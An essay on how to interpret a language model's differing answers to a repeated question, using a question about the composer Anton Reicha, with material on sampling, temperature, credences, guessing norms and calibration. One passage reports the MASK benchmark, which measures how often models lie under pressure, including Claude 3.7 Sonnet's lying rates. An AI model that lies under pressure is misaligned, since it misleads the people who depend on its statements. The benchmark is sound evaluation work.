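# When varying answers from a language model show uncertainty and when they show contradictory beliefs

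## What happens when a model gives different answers to the same question?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Most chat systems choose each token at random, in proportion to its predicted probability, instead of always choosing the most probable one, so the same question can get different answers.

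Usually the answers differ only in wording, but sometimes they differ in substance. Suppose someone asks a model "Did the composer Anton Reicha die in Paris?" and wants a one-word reply. They ask it in 100 separate conversations, so no answer can affect another, and the model answers "yes" 60 times and "no" 40 times. (Reicha did die in Paris, in 1836.) A person who answered this way would seem confused or joking, but it is less clear what to conclude about the model. It may hold two contradictory beliefs, or one belief with moderate confidence, or it may have no belief about Reicha at all and the split may have some other cause.

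The 60% is an answer share, meaning the fraction of a finite sample of answers that were "yes". It is an estimate from the answer distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible answer to this exact prompt under these exact sampling settings. If the draws are independent, a share from 100 draws has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05, so the underlying probability of "yes" could easily be 0.55 or 0.65. Independence seems to fit real models well. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used two fairly small models and resampled the continuations of multiple-choice answers hundreds of times from fixed points in the text. The disagreement between separate sets of samples shrank almost exactly as one over the square root of the sample size (a slope of about −0.48 to −0.49 on logarithmic axes, against −0.5 in theory). For simplicity,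 we will assume that the underlying probability in the Reicha case is exactly 0.6.

### From the prompt to a "yes" or a "no"

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, go through the steps by which a model produces a token. The prompt reaches the network as a sequence of tokens, together with any hidden instructions from the operator. The network passes this sequence through its layers, in what engineers call a forward pass, and arrives at a long list of numbers for the final position. This list is the hidden state, h, and it combines information from the whole prompt. The network then compares h with a learned vector w for each token i in its vocabulary:

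z_i = w_i · h + b_i

Here b_i is a learned constant. The scores z_i are the logits. They can be large, small or negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a model gives "yes" a logit of 2.405 and "no" a logit of 2.0, and every other token scores too low to matter, then "yes" is exp(0.405), or about 1.5, times as probable as "no". Their probabilities are therefore about 0.6 and 0.4.

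Chance enters only at the last step, outside the network, when a pseudo-random number generator produces a number u between 0 and 1. The system prints "yes" if u is below 0.6 and "no" otherwise. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe this step as a weighted lottery, and each of the 100 conversations is a separate draw. Hydari and Iqbal stress that an ordinary forward pass, which comes before this step, contains no random branching, so the network does not try one line of thought in one run and another in the next. Some training methods switch off parts of the network at random, but operators normally disable this when the model is answering questions.

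Operators can change how a model samples its answers. The temperature setting divides the logits before softmax, which makes the probabilities more or less lopsided. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. If that token is "yes", the model would answer "yes" 100 times out of 100 from the same logits that produce mixed answers under sampling.

### What the 100 runs have in common

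Every run starts from the same prompt and weights, so for a one-word answer the network computes the same hidden state, the same logits and the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 each time. Runs that end in "no" differ from runs that end in "yes" only in u, which has no connection with Reicha, Paris, or anything the model learned in training. If the generator starts from the same seed, the same conversations will end in "no" again. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with identical weights, prompts, random streams and arithmetic must produce identical text.

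Suppose a model is asked the same question 100 times and gives a one-word answer each time, "yes" in 60 runs and "no" in 40. Whatever attitude the model has to the question, it has the same attitude in all 100 runs, so the split doesn't mean that it was sure of "yes" in 60 runs and sure of "no" in the other 40.

This rules out a model that switches between two states of mind, but it doesn't show what the single state is. The model might be moderately confident in an answer, or it might have no belief about the question. It might even hold two incompatible beliefs at once, as people sometimes do, since nothing in how a network works excludes this. Showing that a model contradicts itself requires evidence other than different answers from separate runs.

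Hardware can also cause a model's output to vary. Computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. Servers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions depends on which requests share a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these differences can change the output even under greedy decoding, when the two top scores are nearly equal. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured variation in the probabilities themselves. They ran the same prompts 50 times per configuration on several small open models and four types of chip, and recorded the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%.

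The variation was concentrated in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, a range that includes the Reicha answers. This is because, with two candidate tokens, softmax turns a small change δ in the gap between their logits into a change of about p(1 − p)δ in probability, which is 0.24δ when p is 0.6 but only 0.01δ when p is 0.99. So on a busy server, "the same distribution in every run" is an idealisation, and the probability might be 0.59 in one conversation and 0.61 in another. But the difference comes from which other users' requests happened to be on the chip at the time, so it would be odd to call it a change of mind.

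### Answers longer than one word

When the model instead writes a paragraph before giving its answer, the system appends each sampled token to the prompt, and the network computes the next distribution from the longer text. From the second token on, two runs can have different inputs and therefore different hidden states.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked who the British head of state is and begins by writing the current year. It then names Queen Elizabeth if it sampled "2021" and King Charles if it sampled "2024". Either name has a probability close to 1 by the time it appears, so that probability shows none of the uncertainty present a few tokens earlier. They looked for such forking tokens in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by resampling many continuations from each point in an answer. In one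 trivia question, the correct actress remained the most likely final answer until the 34th token, when the distribution collapsed onto the wrong actress. Some forks occurred at punctuation marks. They suggest that in such cases the model may not have planned its answer before it began to write, and may in effect be deciding as it goes.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how much a model's answers vary because of the reasoning sampled before them. They gave two models each case several times, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, and sampled a new chain of reasoning each time. They then asked for a probability repeatedly after each chain. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the chains of reasoning.

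A run that says "yes" after a paragraph may therefore be in a different state from a run that says "no". Whether this makes the model inconsistent depends on what holds the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from the instance, which is those weights together with the text they are processing. If instances hold the beliefs, the two runs are like jurors who heard the same evidence and reasoned their way to different verdicts. They disagree with each other, but neither contradicts itself. If the weights hold the beliefs, the natural place to look for them is the state before the first token of the answer, which is the same in every run.

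### Belief, credence and contradiction

Philosophers use "belief" for two attitudes, and how to interpret the 60/40 split depends heavily on which one is meant. Believing something outright means taking it to be true. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Reicha died in Paris thinks he probably did, but would not be astonished to learn otherwise. On most views, she does not believe outright either that he died there or that he didn't.

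A credence also differs from a belief about a probability. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being 99% confident that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is.

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether rules of rationality apply to language models at all, and they concentrate on coherence norms, the rules about how a believer's attitudes should fit together. For outright belief the basic norm is that one ought not to believe p and also believe not-p. Someone who believes both that Reicha died in Paris and that he did not is contradicting herself. For credences the corresponding norm is

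cr(p) = 1 − cr(not-p)

and here 0.6 and 0.4 are exactly right. A forecaster who is 60% confident of rain had better be 40% confident of no rain. So the same pair of numbers that looks like a contradiction to someone thinking of outright beliefs is what coherence requires of a believer who is unsure.

The reason for the credence norm is accuracy. One common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between a believer's credences and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one). Take a believer with a credence of 0.6 in p and also 0.6 in not-p. Her score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether p is true or false. With a credence of 0.5 in each, she would score 0.50 in both cases, which is more accurate. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that something like this is true of every incoherent set of credences, and Hofweber and colleagues rely on his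 result.

The model's 60% and 40% add up to 100% because they are the shares of two possible answers to one prompt, so the total is not evidence that the model is coherent. Testing coherence requires a second question, such as "Is it the case that Reicha did not die in Paris?" If the model also says "yes" to that question 60% of the time, its two credences sum to 1.2. The definition of credence used by Hofweber and colleagues allows this result. They define a model's credence in p as the probability that it assents when asked whether p, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents, and they deliberately do not assume that the model assents to not-p as often as it dissents from p.

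Hofweber and colleagues think the norms of rationality don't apply to a base model, one trained only to predict text, because its internal states aren't beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant isn't making a mistake just because he isn't one. The standard for a base model's internal states is how well they help to predict text, and the text of the internet is full of contradictions. If some authors write that Reicha died in Paris and others that he died in Vienna, a base model that produces both answers is working as it was trained to. On this view, such a model is arational, meaning that it is neither rational nor irrational.

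Hofweber and colleagues argue that post-training can make truth a standard for a model's states, because the people who rate its answers can reward truthfulness. They concede one weakness in this argument, which is that raters reward what they believe is true. Their contrast with models trained only to predict text is also open to objection. Such a model may have to keep track of what is true in order to predict well, and on many accounts of belief that would be enough. A post-trained model also still carries the effects of its first training, so when it is inconsistent, as they admit, it is hard to say whether it has failed to be rational or succeeded in imitating inconsistent text.

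### Four readings of the split

The simplest reading of the split is that the model has a credence of about 0.6, and sampling expresses it. Much practical work assumes something like this. Keeling and Street give the example of asking a model who directed *Fight Club*. If it answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, researchers put its confidence at around 95%. If this reading is right, the 0.6 should also show up in the model's other responses. The model should give a probability near 60% when asked how likely it is that Reicha died in Paris, and it should say "yes" to the negated question about 40% of the time. If offered a bet that gains r points if he died in Paris and loses one point if he did not, it should tend to accept when r is above two-thirds and decline when r is below. Smolin and Wilder built a test on this idea. It infers one number from a model's responses to some of 16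 different prompts, then checks whether that number predicts the model's responses to the rest. An exact match is unlikely, since stated probabilities also vary between runs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports an average standard deviation of about 0.10 when the same model gets the same prompt repeatedly.

The answers may also vary because the model imitates different authors, each of whom is certain. Suppose that, among authors in the training text who mention Reicha's death, 60% say Paris and 40% say Vienna, all with complete assurance. A model that continues text in the manner of one author or another will split its answers 60/40. On this mixture reading, if the model is asked "How sure are you?" in the same conversation, it should be very sure of its answer, whether that was "yes" or "no". Hints about who is speaking should change the split considerably. The negated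 question can't distinguish the mixture from a single credence, because confident authors in those proportions would also produce 40% "yes" to it. The mixture reading is compatible with the one-state argument, as long as the mixture lies in the single distribution that every run shares.

The model may also be guessing. Perhaps it has learned that yes/no questions call for a "yes" or a "no", has nothing stored about where Reicha died, and produces one of the two words with a habitual lean towards "yes". Its answers would then reflect no belief about Reicha. If so, it should also answer "yes" about 60% of the time when the question is about an invented composer, or when the original question is negated. The "yes" shares for the original question and its negation would then add up to an incoherent 1.2. The model's bets and stated probabilities would have no reason to match its share of "yes"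 answers. Near-even splits do occur in practice, at least when the wording changes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that stronger models gave nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" to reworded versions of a question, while weaker ones such as Llama-3.1 came closer to 1:1. Weak models would show this pattern whether they were unsure or guessing.

Finally, the 60% figure may depend more on the experimenter's choices than on the model. Temperature affects it, and so does the treatment of replies that are neither "yes" nor "no". For example, 54 "yes", 36 "no" and 10 refusals become 60/40 if the refusals are discarded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the prompt moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. If the figure is an artefact, it should change when someone alters a detail that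 has no bearing on Reicha, such as asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". This reading can also be true alongside one of the others, since a model might have a credence of 0.8 that a badly chosen procedure reports as 0.6.

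## Can the share of "yes" answers be read as a degree of belief?

Researchers who test language models often report how confident a model is in its answers. Keeling and Street argue that these reports are usually meant literally. On this reading, a model that is 60% confident that Reicha died in Paris has a credence of 0.6, which is a real internal state that helps to explain what the model does. An engineer who only wants well-calibrated numbers (claims marked 80% turn out true about 80% of the time) doesn't need to know what the numbers measure. But many researchers also want models to be honest about their own confidence, which calibration doesn't guarantee, because a model could produce well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a careful expert.

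Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive. A small separate network can use a model's hidden states to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence the model is processing is true. So the hidden states contain some information about truth, but this doesn't show that the model stores a degree of confidence for each proposition.

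If models have credences, there are three common ways to measure them. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and take the number it gives. She can ask the original question many times and take the share of each answer. Or she can read the probability of "yes" directly from the network's output. For one-word answers, the last two methods measure the same quantity, so any objection to one also applies to the other.

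The model also samples the confidence it states, so if it says "75%" in one conversation, it might have said "60%" with a different draw. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't identify a credence, though many reports together might. If nearly all of 100 reports fall between 93% and 97%, it is reasonable to think the model is about 95% sure. A person with a credence of 0.95 might also give slightly different figures on different days.

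### Which tokens count as "yes"?

A language model assigns output probabilities to tokens, whereas credences are degrees of belief in propositions. Keeling and Street therefore look for a bridge principle, a rule for inferring credences from output probabilities. They consider three and reject them all.

Suppose the Reicha question produces these probabilities for the first token: "Yes" 0.45, "Yeah" 0.09, "No" 0.30, "Nope" 0.06 and "Probably" 0.06. The remaining 0.04 is spread over tokens that don't answer the question. The simple bridge principle uses only the first number:

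cr(X) = p(Yes | s_X)

Here X is the proposition and s_X is a prompt asking the model to affirm or deny it. The model's credence would be 0.45. But "Yeah" affirms X as much as "Yes" does, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

The additive principle includes the synonyms. If A is the set of all tokens that mean "yes", then

cr(X) = Σ_{t in A} p(t | s_X)

This gives 0.54. The equivalent sum for "no" is 0.36, so the two add up to 0.90 rather than 1. Part of the shortfall comes from irrelevant tokens, since a model gives at least a tiny probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "triangle". A slight rise in the probability of "triangle" shouldn't count as a drop in the model's confidence about Reicha.

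The normalised principle removes these tokens by dividing by the total for "yes" and "no". If D is the set of tokens that mean "no", then

cr(X) = Σ_{t in A} p(t | s_X) / (Σ_{t in A} p(t | s_X) + Σ_{t in D} p(t | s_X))

The result is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. Anyone who throws out unusable replies and reports the share of "yes" among the rest is applying this rule, and Hofweber and colleagues use a definition of credence with the same form.

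The rule also discards "probably", "unlikely", "perhaps" and "unsure". Unlike "triangle", these words express an attitude to the proposition, so they are evidence about the model's credence. They hardly matter in the example above, but suppose a model answers "probably" 90% of the time, "yes" 6% and "no" 4%. The normalised principle gives it a credence of 0.60 from a tenth of its answers.

A better rule would have to count hedged answers, but Keeling and Street know of no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 70% chance of saying "yes" to get one number. The 12% is how likely the model is to say "probably", which is separate from how much confidence the word expresses. A researcher could avoid the problem by allowing only "yes" or "no", but then a model that would have said "probably" has to guess, and it isn't obvious how often it should say "yes" when it is unsure.

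Their last objection applies to any rule of this kind. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are about the same proposition, but a model can give "yes" a different probability for each. A rule that uses one prompt therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of wording. Keeling and Street mention that researchers could sample across several wordings, but say this would need its own justification. The problem is more serious when the differences are larger. If one wording gave 0.58 and another gave 0.62, it would be pedantic to deny, because of this objection alone, that the model's credence was about 0.6. If they gave 0.3 and 0.9, there would be no single number to report.

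### Temperature and truncation

Even with a fixed prompt and an agreed list of synonyms, the share depends on how the operator samples. Temperature, T, divides the logits, so when there are only two possible answers it raises the odds of "yes" to the power 1/T. If p is the probability of "yes" at temperature 1, the share at temperature T will be about

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

In the Reicha case the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 1.5² = 2.25, so the model says "yes" about 69% of the time. At 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the share rises to 98%. At 2 they fall to √1.5, or about 1.22, and the share is 55%. The same calculation for two other starting points gives:

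| Share at temperature 1 | At temperature 2 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 67% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 81% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

If the model has a credence, it is presumably encoded in the weights, and an operator can't change it by adjusting the temperature, which is applied after the network has computed its output. So Keeling and Street conclude that the share of "yes" answers can't be a reliable sign of a credence if any temperature is allowed.

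This distortion is easy to undo for one-word answers. If 69% of the answers are "yes" at a temperature of 0.5, taking the square root of the odds gives back the original 60%. This correction doesn't work for longer answers, because temperature affects every token and so changes what the model writes before it reaches its conclusion.

Truncation can do more damage. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability passes some threshold, then draws only from that set. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, a threshold of 0.9 keeps both and the share stays at 60%. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only "yes", and the share jumps to 100%. (A related method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens, and with k = 1 it is the same as greedy decoding.)

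Truncation can also bias the share without removing every "yes" or every "no" answer. In the example with synonyms, a threshold of 0.8 keeps "Yes", "No" and "Yeah", which together have a probability of 0.84, and drops "Nope" and "Probably". The share of affirmative answers is now 0.54 / 0.84, or 64%, only because "Nope" was slightly less probable than "Yeah". We can't correct this afterwards from the answers alone, because a dropped token never appears in them, whatever its original probability was.

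Keeling and Street reply to both problems. Developers typically use a temperature of 1 in training, so the probabilities at that setting are the ones the model learned. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 1 excludes no tokens and draws each one with those probabilities. They suggest that these settings are not arbitrary and that using them avoids the distortion.

This seems right, although it fits base models best. At temperature 1, a base model's probabilities are learned estimates of how often each token follows a given text. Post-training changes these probabilities for other purposes, so it is less clear what they estimate in a chat model.

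The reply also settles only which number to use. Keeling and Street say that there is still no positive account of why a model's credences should show up in its answers. If a model has a credence of 0.6 that Reicha died in Paris, that alone doesn't explain why it would say "yes" with a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.9 or 1. They leave open that someone could propose a mechanism, and researchers have since suggested that some kinds of training provide one.

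### Why would an unsure model ever say "no"?

There is a reason to expect a model with a credence of 0.6 to say "yes" every time. In *Guesswork*, a forthcoming book on what it means for a credence to be accurate, Horowitz (2026) describes someone who is 75% confident that the path home is to the left. If she has to say "left" or "right" and only wants to be correct, she should say "left". Horowitz's general rule is that when you have to choose between two propositions, you may guess only the one in which your credence is higher, or either one if your credences are equal.

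The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that the model's credence in "yes" is c and that it says "yes" with probability s. By its own lights, its chance of being right is

sc + (1 − s)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + s(2c − 1)

If c is above 0.5, expected accuracy increases with s, so the best policy is to always say "yes" (s = 1). With a credence of 0.6, this policy gives an expected accuracy of 60%. Saying "yes" in only 60% of answers lowers it to 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%.

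If models answered in the way Horowitz recommends, we could learn almost nothing about their credence from the share. Credences of 0.51 and 0.99 would both produce "yes" 100 times out of 100, and a mixture of answers would be permissible only at exactly 0.5. A 60/40 split would then be evidence against a credence of 0.6. This forced-choice objection is more damaging than the objections about synonyms and temperature because it would apply even if the measurement were perfect. It does not affect stated confidence in the same way. A believer with a credence of 0.6 who wants to be accurate has good reason to say "60%" when asked for a number, but no obvious reason to say "no" 40% of the time.

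The same problem arises when there are more than two possible answers. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) consider a guess about where Latif will go to law school, when the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a sensible guess, even though it is probably wrong, but "Harvard" is not. They propose that a guess must not include one answer while leaving out a more probable one. A model that sampled its answer from these credences would break this rule whenever it named a school other than Yale, which would happen in about 62 conversations out of 100, including about 12 in which it said "NYU".

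Dorst and Mandelkern also point out that the right guess depends on the question. If someone asks "Will Latif go to Yale?", the better guess is "no", since there is a 62% chance that he won't. A good guesser with a credence of 0.38 would therefore always name Yale in response to the first question and never answer "yes" to the second, so neither share would be close to 38%.

Some variation is compatible with good guessing. "Yale or Harvard" is also a reasonable answer, because it is less informative but more likely to be true, and Dorst and Mandelkern think guessers are free to weigh these two aims differently. So if a model asked where Reicha died says "Paris" in some runs and "France" in others, it could be weighing the aims differently while its credences stay the same. But a yes/no question doesn't offer a choice between a more informative answer and a safer one.

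### People who match probabilities

The forced-choice objection describes how a guesser ought to behave, but people often behave differently. In experiments where one lever pays out more often than another, many people choose each lever roughly in proportion to how often it pays out, instead of always choosing the better one. Psychologists call this probability matching. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) propose in *One and Done?* that people do this because they answer by sampling from their beliefs. On this account, someone choosing between a bridge and a tunnel imagines one or two ways the traffic might be, then picks the route that would be better in those cases.

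Vul and colleagues take some of their evidence from an earlier study that asked people to predict ordinary quantities, such as how long a cake will take to bake if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction, but individual answers were spread out in much the same way as real baking times, as though each person had thought of one cake. That spread might only show that different people have different beliefs about cakes, but Vul and colleagues also cite experiments in which one person made several guesses about the same thing. The errors in those guesses were independent, as they would be if each guess were a fresh sample.

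In their model, a person draws k samples and goes with the majority. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and k is 1, she says "yes" 60% of the time, as the language model does. With five samples she says "yes" about 68% of the time, and with very many samples she almost always does. Vul and colleagues argue that a single sample can still be the best policy, because thinking takes time that she could spend on other decisions. They find that one sample per decision brings the highest return when right answers gain as much as wrong answers lose and acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. People also seem to adjust to the stakes. Across 25 experiments on probability matching, people came closer to always choosing the better option in the experiments where they had more to gain from doing so (a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales).

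To measure how close people came, Vul and colleagues use a formula from the psychologist Duncan Luce. If an option has a probability p of being right and a person chooses it with frequency s, then

(p / (1 − p))^L = s / (1 − s)

An exponent L of 1 means that she matches probabilities, and a larger exponent means that she comes closer to always choosing the better option. This is the temperature formula with L in place of 1/T. A language model sampled at temperature 1 matches its own output probabilities, and under greedy decoding it always gives the more probable answer. Drawing several samples can have the same effect as a temperature between these two settings. If each sample has a 60% chance of being "yes", someone who keeps drawing until one answer is two ahead of the other will end up with "yes" 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of the time, which is the share at temperature 0.5.

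An agent with a credence of 0.6 can produce a 60/40 split, and people may do something similar. But the explanation for people, that stopping after one sample saves time, doesn't apply to language models. A network computes the probability of every token before any sampling, so picking the most probable one takes no more work than sampling. Its answers split because the operator chose to sample instead.

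This may not fully answer the forced-choice objection, because the network controls how lopsided the probabilities are. When a random-number generator picks "no", the model hasn't made a bad guess. It has only supplied the probabilities, and these might reveal its credence more directly than a person's considered guess would. But if the network has learned to give correct answers, and it has some internal sign that "yes" is more likely to be correct, it could give "yes" a much higher logit and say it nearly every time. Some evidence suggests that strong models do decide in roughly this way, by a threshold. For such a model, a share of 95% might go with a credence of only 0.7.

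Reading the share of "yes" answers as a degree of belief therefore requires an assumption about how the model turns its confidence into answers, which may hold for some models and not others. The assumption is most plausible when training encouraged the model to spread its probability over several answers, and least plausible when training rewarded only correct answers.

### When does the model believe that Reicha died in Paris?

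Even if the assumption holds and the model's credence is 0.6, the model may not believe outright that Reicha died in Paris. The usual way to connect credence with outright belief is the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, which says that you should believe a proposition if your credence in it is high enough. Philosophers disagree about the threshold, but most have assumed that it is well above 0.5. If it is 0.9, the model believes neither that Reicha died in Paris nor that he didn't. If the model's credences are coherent, it can't believe both under any threshold above 0.5, because the two credences sum to 1 and so can't both be more than half.

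The threshold has to apply to the credence, not to the observed share of "yes" answers. At a temperature of 0.1, the same model answers "yes" 98% of the time and would pass a threshold of 0.95, although it is no more confident than before.

Lockean beliefs can still conflict in larger groups. Take a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, and a threshold of 0.95. A believer has a credence of 0.99 that any given ticket will lose, so she believes of each one that it will lose. She also believes that one of them will win. These 101 beliefs can't all be true, yet her credences are coherent. So a set of answers that can't all be right doesn't prove that a model is confused, even if the model would give each answer nearly every time.

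Holguín (2022) argues in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* that thinking something requires much less than a high credence. In his example, one person holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, it is reasonable to name the person with 48 tickets, although she will probably lose. Holguín holds that to think something is to guess it as the answer to the question at hand. He notes that "thinks" and "believes" seem to mean the same thing in ordinary English, so his account may also apply to belief.

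A Lockean can't accommodate this by lowering the threshold. In Dorst and Mandelkern's law school example, the threshold would have to be below 38% for "Yale" to pass, but then "Harvard or Stanford" would also pass, at 50%, and that is not a sensible guess. Whether a guess is sensible depends on how it ranks against the alternatives, not on how probable it is.

If Holguín is right, then a model with a credence of 0.6 can think that Reicha died in Paris, in the sense that a person might say "I think so, but I'm not sure". Other philosophers want to keep a more demanding notion of belief. *Strong belief is ordinary* accepts that the arguments for a weak sense of "believe" are important, but denies that they show the strong notion used in epistemology to be merely a technical invention. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything in the model and still disagree about whether it believes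 that Reicha died in Paris, because one uses "believes" to mean "that is its best guess" and the other uses it to mean something closer to "it takes this as settled".

Some researchers need a definition of belief that they can apply automatically to thousands of answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie, which it defines as making a statement that the model doesn't believe, with the aim of getting someone else to accept it. It puts each model in situations that encourage a false statement, then compares the statement with the model's answers under neutral conditions. This comparison requires first deciding what the model believes.

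The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times without any pressure. For yes/no propositions, they also ask two related questions. A second language model converts each reply into a definite answer, or marks it as no answer if it is noncommittal. If all the answers agree, the researchers count the model as having a belief. If not, they record "no belief" and don't count the model as lying, whatever it says under pressure.

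This rule does not use credences, but we can calculate how often a model with a given share of "yes" answers would pass it. If the share is 60%, the chance that three independent answers agree is 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. At 90% the chance is 73%, and at 99% it is 97%. The rule therefore works like a Lockean threshold with a very blurred edge. In about a quarter of the cases where a model split 60/40 passed, the rule would credit it with the belief that Reicha did *not* die in Paris.

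The related questions make the test stricter, and they can also expose a model that says "yes" to everything. Such a model would give the same answer all three times without having any belief about Reicha, but it would fail a related question whose consistent answer is "no". Ren and colleagues find that larger models pass their consistency checks more often, and they take this as support for the idea that models have beliefs. More agreement between repetitions could simply mean that larger models have more lopsided answer distributions. Agreement across different questions is harder to explain that way.

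Some outside evidence also supports the rule. Ren and colleagues took statements that GPT-4o had made under pressure and later asked the model, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether the statements were true. Its replies matched the benchmark's label of "lie" or "honest" in 83.6% of cases.

The benchmark uses a very different standard for lies than for beliefs. It does not credit the model with a belief if even one of three answers deviates from the others. In a stricter version of the test, Ren and colleagues run each pressure prompt ten times and count the model as lying if it lies even once. The proportion of examples in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied rose from 26.6% with one run to 42.1% with ten. If it had had a 26.6% chance of lying in every run of every example, the second figure would have been about 95%. Most examples must therefore have produced nearly the same verdict every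 time, and only a minority varied much.

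## When does a model's answer share match how often it is right?

Keeling and Street objected that nobody had explained why a model's credences should show up in its answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) have since proposed part of an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They argue that ordinary next-token training tends to make a model's answer shares match how often it is right. Such a model's most common answer should be right on about 60% of the questions where it gives that answer 60% of the time.

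If a model's answer shares track its accuracy across thousands of questions, it is harder to dismiss them as an artefact of sampling. But calibration is measured over many questions, so it can't show that 60% was the right share for Reicha in particular.

### Measuring calibration from repeated answers

The same answer to an open question can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use a "collapsing function", which groups all possible answers by meaning. They sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Where necessary, a second language model shortens each answer and groups the short forms that mean the same thing, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". For maths problems, a simple program can compare the final results.

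If p(z | x) is the probability that the model responds to question x with the text z, then the probability of class k is

π(k) = Σ_{z in class k} p(z | x)

The model's confidence on that question is the largest of these probabilities, which the researchers estimate from the share of the most common class. Suppose that 30 of the 50 answers to "Where did Anton Reicha die?" mean Paris, 15 mean Vienna and 5 mean Prague. The model's confidence is then about 60%, and it counts as right because its most common answer is correct. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

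P(most common answer is right | its probability is c) = c

This definition ignores the less common answers, so it doesn't require answers with a 30% share to be right 30% of the time. For yes/no questions this doesn't matter, because whenever the more common answer is wrong, the other one is right.

### Why next-token training might calibrate the shares

Training a base model means lowering its loss, which for each token of real text is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. Nakkiran and colleagues imagine a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right only 60% of the time. If these are yes/no questions, its average loss is

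−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model's confidence on these questions were 60% instead, the loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

No other confidence gives a lower loss. A confidence of 99% would give a loss of about 1.85, because the loss is very large each time the other answer is right.

Base models can avoid the forced-choice objection, which applies to guessers who only want to be correct, because next-token training scores the probabilities a model assigns. When "yes" is right 60% of the time, the best probability to give it is 0.6.

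The argument is harder to make for longer answers. Nakkiran and colleagues consider adjustments that multiply the probability of every answer in the most common class by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to add to 1. The factor can depend only on the model's confidence. For example, multiplying by about 0.64 and rescaling turns a confidence of 70% into 60%. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no such adjustment would lower its loss, and they prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. They also prove a version for approximately calibrated models.

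The rest of their argument is a conjecture. They assume that pretraining makes all the easy improvements, so no adjustment that a base model could easily have learned should improve it much. Earlier theoretical work proves only a weaker version of this.

It remains to say which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to name Paris less often it has to change the probabilities of its first words. Let g(t) be the probability that an answer beginning with token t ends up in the most common class. If the adjustment multiplies that class by a factor m, the new probability of t is

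p′(t) ∝ p(t) × [1 + (m − 1) g(t)]

Suppose that 80% of answers beginning with "He" name Paris, and 30% of those beginning with "Records" do. With m = 0.64, the adjustment multiplies the probability of "He" by 0.71 and the probability of "Records" by 0.89 before rescaling. To make this change, the model needs some estimate, before it writes anything, of which answer each opening is likely to lead to.

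Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had access to these estimates. This shows that the adjustment is simple to compute, but not that a model would learn it in training. As a heuristic, they propose that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer. One-word answers to yes/no questions meet this condition automatically, because the distribution over the first token is the distribution over answers.

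*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a cruder adjustment, which multiplies the probability of every response above a fixed threshold by the same factor. If some factor other than 1 would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum. A calibrated base model must therefore sometimes make errors, because it gives some probability to wrong answers whenever it is unsure.

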